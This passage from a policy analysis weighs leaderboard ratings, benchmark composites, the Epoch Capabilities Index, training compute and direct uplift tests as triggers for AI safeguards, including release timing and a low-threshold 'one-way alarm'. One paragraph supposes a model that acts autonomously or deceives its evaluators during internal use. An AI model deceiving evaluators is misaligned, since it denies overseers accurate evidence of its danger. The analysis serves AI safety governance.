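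Using the upper end of the interval also gives developers a reason to support thorough testing. A model with a true rating of 1480 would falsely activate the trigger 74 per cent of the time with a margin of 30 points, but less than 1 per cent of the time with a margin of 9 points. The larger margin takes about 500 decisive comparisons, and the smaller takes about 5,700. If each comparison is as slow as in *GDPval*, the smaller margin would require at least 5,700 hours of work, or about $570,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is probably much less than the cost of delaying a major product.

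The operator should set the number of comparisons before testing starts. If it could stop whenever the result looked favourable, a model would have many chances to fall below the threshold by luck. Some developers already write down their methods and scoring rules before an assessment, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators often find flaws only after a test has begun. The rule should therefore include a procedure for repairing the test, and the duty should apply until the operator has a valid result.

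The regulator would have to derive the threshold from direct tests of the reference models, since nothing here shows that 1500 is right. With only six models, those tests would leave a wide range of possible thresholds between the most capable harmless model and the least capable dangerous one.

### The result has to come before release

A public rating usually arrives too late to decide which safeguards a model needs at launch. Arena needs at least 1,000 votes to rate a model and usually lists it only once people can use it, so an unassessed model would reach the public before the trigger could apply.

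Private testing gives the developer an earlier result, but Arena's visitors still have to use the unreleased model to produce the votes. If the model could help with a serious attack, at least 1,000 battles with anonymous visitors would already be a limited release.

A panel could compare models before release, but 60 judges working 30 hours a week would need just over three weeks to complete 5,700 hours of comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum says that automated benchmark comparisons take days, and that tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Developers would have to plan for the panel early or accept a delay.

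Even testing three weeks before launch is too late for some dangers. A model that can act autonomously or deceive its evaluators might cause harm during internal use, and a sophisticated attacker could steal the weights before release. Developers need cheaper, automated tests during training for these cases. They could save time by sending the panel a version from late in training, but the final version might be more capable, and the methods for checking whether it is are not yet reliable.

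The operator should also repeat the test, because better prompts and tools can reveal new abilities after launch and make the earlier result out of date. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies behind the frontier, calls for fuller evaluations at least every six months once a model has passed its initial thresholds. It also requires them for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, where effective compute accounts for better algorithms.

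### Benchmarks do a similar job more cheaply

Developers already compare new models with ones they have assessed. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer checks whether a new model consistently scores below one the developer has already judged safe. If it does, the new model may need no further tests. A new model may also be acceptable if it performs like an assessed one and will have the same safeguards. This approach is close to the reference rule but uses benchmark scores instead of votes.

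In July 2026, Anthropic made a comparison like this between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and found no new concerning alignment properties. But it reached separate conclusions about automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons.

Benchmark comparisons are quick, and the style of a correct answer doesn't affect its mark. They are less reliable near a dangerous level of capability, where a small rise in the score might reflect a large change in what the model can do. Companies also run the same benchmark in different ways, and the best models eventually get almost every question right.

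METR's draft uses benchmarks to decide which models need fuller evaluations. A company fills in maximum scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming, set below those of the best models of early 2024, and a model that reaches any one of them needs fuller evaluations. So does a model that doesn't score low on tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, or whose developer trained it specially on chemical or biological data. A harmless model is quite likely to meet one of these many conditions, but the consequence is only more testing. The draft can't help rank current frontier models, because all of them would exceed limits based on early 2024 models.

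Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combined four benchmarks into one score for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They ran 33 models on the benchmarks and, like Ren and colleagues, used the first principal component as the score. To calculate the score, the regulator writes each result as a proportion, multiplies it by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), 2.60 for MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), 2.30 for MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and 1.98 for HumanEval (programming).

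Hobbhahn and colleagues set an illustrative threshold at GPT-4o's score of 0.99. Anyone can calculate a new model's score, and the regulator can see which results produced it.

They tested whether small errors would change the ranking by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result. The rank correlation was 0.966, so only about 9 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. The overall ranking is therefore stable, but Mistral Large scored 0.94, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone would have taken it to the threshold. As with Arena's ratings, models close to the threshold are the hardest to classify.

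A benchmark setup error can cause a missed trigger. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of space before it submitted an answer, a fault that Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. To save money, they also propose exempting models that score below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro from further tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9 per cent, so the setup error would have exempted it at the first step.

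They recommend changing the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. This keeps the test current, but a model could fall out of the category without becoming less capable. A safeguard trigger should keep its threshold fixed unless new evidence shows that the danger has changed.

### A capability index as a threshold

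The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates a model's capability *C*, a benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope α together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, about 145, but different slopes. A model whose capability improves from 140 to 150 should rise from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models near that level more clearly.

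The index needs no voters. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings. That suits a safety trigger, because an attacker would also choose the best setting. But like Arena's ratings, the index's values have no meaning by themselves, and they can shift when Epoch AI adds new data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the index is not tied to anything outside the benchmarks, such as the length of task a model can complete.

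A single number can also hide a specialised danger. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Ho and colleagues found that their method underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash. A narrower index could help. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits.

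Anthropic used its own version of the index in a threshold decision when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. It combined public and internal results on about 300 models to see whether progress had accelerated. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The estimated rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic divided the trend.

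Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research and argued that the trend reflected work done before the model existed. Both points are relevant because the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. But Anthropic kept the most direct evidence confidential, so outsiders could not fully check it. Anthropic was also less confident in this conclusion than in those for earlier models. A rule written in advance would have limited the company's discretion, but it might also have triggered falsely.

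Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. A panel has a similar problem when a new model beats all the references. The operator can solve it by adding a stronger reference, which is often easier than writing a harder benchmark.

### Compute and direct tests

Training compute is the only measure here that a developer can estimate before the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is currently the best way to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. A developer can't lower a model's training compute by making its answers less pleasant. But, as Koessler and colleagues argued, compute is too imprecise to use as more than an initial filter.

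Direct tests are the most relevant to danger. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes bottleneck assessments, which test a skill that experts think attackers lack, from threat simulations, which cover a large part of an attack. In one kind of simulation, some novices attempt a safe version of a laboratory procedure with the model and others attempt it without. The difference in their success rates estimates how much the model helps.

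These tests can also miss dangers if experts choose the wrong bottleneck or an attacker combines two models that each fail alone. Simulations with people also need large groups. If 20 per cent of novices succeed without a model, a trial with 50 people in each group has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent, but would often miss a smaller rise that still mattered. The Frontier Model Forum says that such studies may be too expensive to run for every model.

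Evaluators could use a comparison panel after automated benchmarks and before full simulations. The panel would be slower than the benchmarks but could assess open-ended work that they cannot score, and its result could help evaluators decide which models justify a simulation. It shouldn't replace direct tests, because an answer that experts prefer may still fail when someone tries to use it.

### Could a high rating serve as a one-way alarm?

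A defender of public ratings might accept all these objections and propose a more modest role, in which a high rating would lead to further tests but a low one would not exempt a model from assessment. This avoids the worst use of a rating, which would be to excuse a model such as GPT-6 Astra from assessment because voters preferred other models.

The restriction on low ratings is essential. Suppose one in twenty low-rated models needs safeguards, and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false trigger. An exemption is then justified only if the chance that a model needs safeguards is below 1 per cent, and here it is 5 per cent. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) makes a similar point about general capability scores. A model below the frontier can still be dangerous, so he recommends combining a capability trigger with tests for specific harms.

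A comparison-based trigger is useful only if it flags models that other rules miss. The largest developers already test their leading models for dangerous capabilities, so a high rating for one of those models would usually start tests that were going to happen anyway. The trigger would be more useful for a capable model from a smaller company, especially if the model fell below a compute threshold.

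As a hypothetical example, suppose that every year 100 models are flagged by no other test, and two of them need safeguards. If a comparison-based trigger selects ten of the 100, including one of those two, evaluators assess nine models unnecessarily to find one that needs safeguards. If they chose ten at random each year, they would find one only about once every five years. Even a weak signal can therefore be worthwhile when the follow-up is a few days of automated tests.

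Because the follow-up requires few resources, the regulator could set the alarm well below the top of the leaderboard. In October 2026, an alarm at 1480 would have covered at least 22 entries, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, compared with six under the score rule at 1500. The alarm could also feed into existing procedures. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and an unexpectedly high rating would be a reasonable prompt for the panel to look more closely.

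The alarm would still be late. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or restrict access after a worrying test result. But it can't recall weights it has published, and small developers of open models are among those most likely to escape other tests. With these developers, the alarm would mainly help the regulator warn potential targets and test their next models before release.
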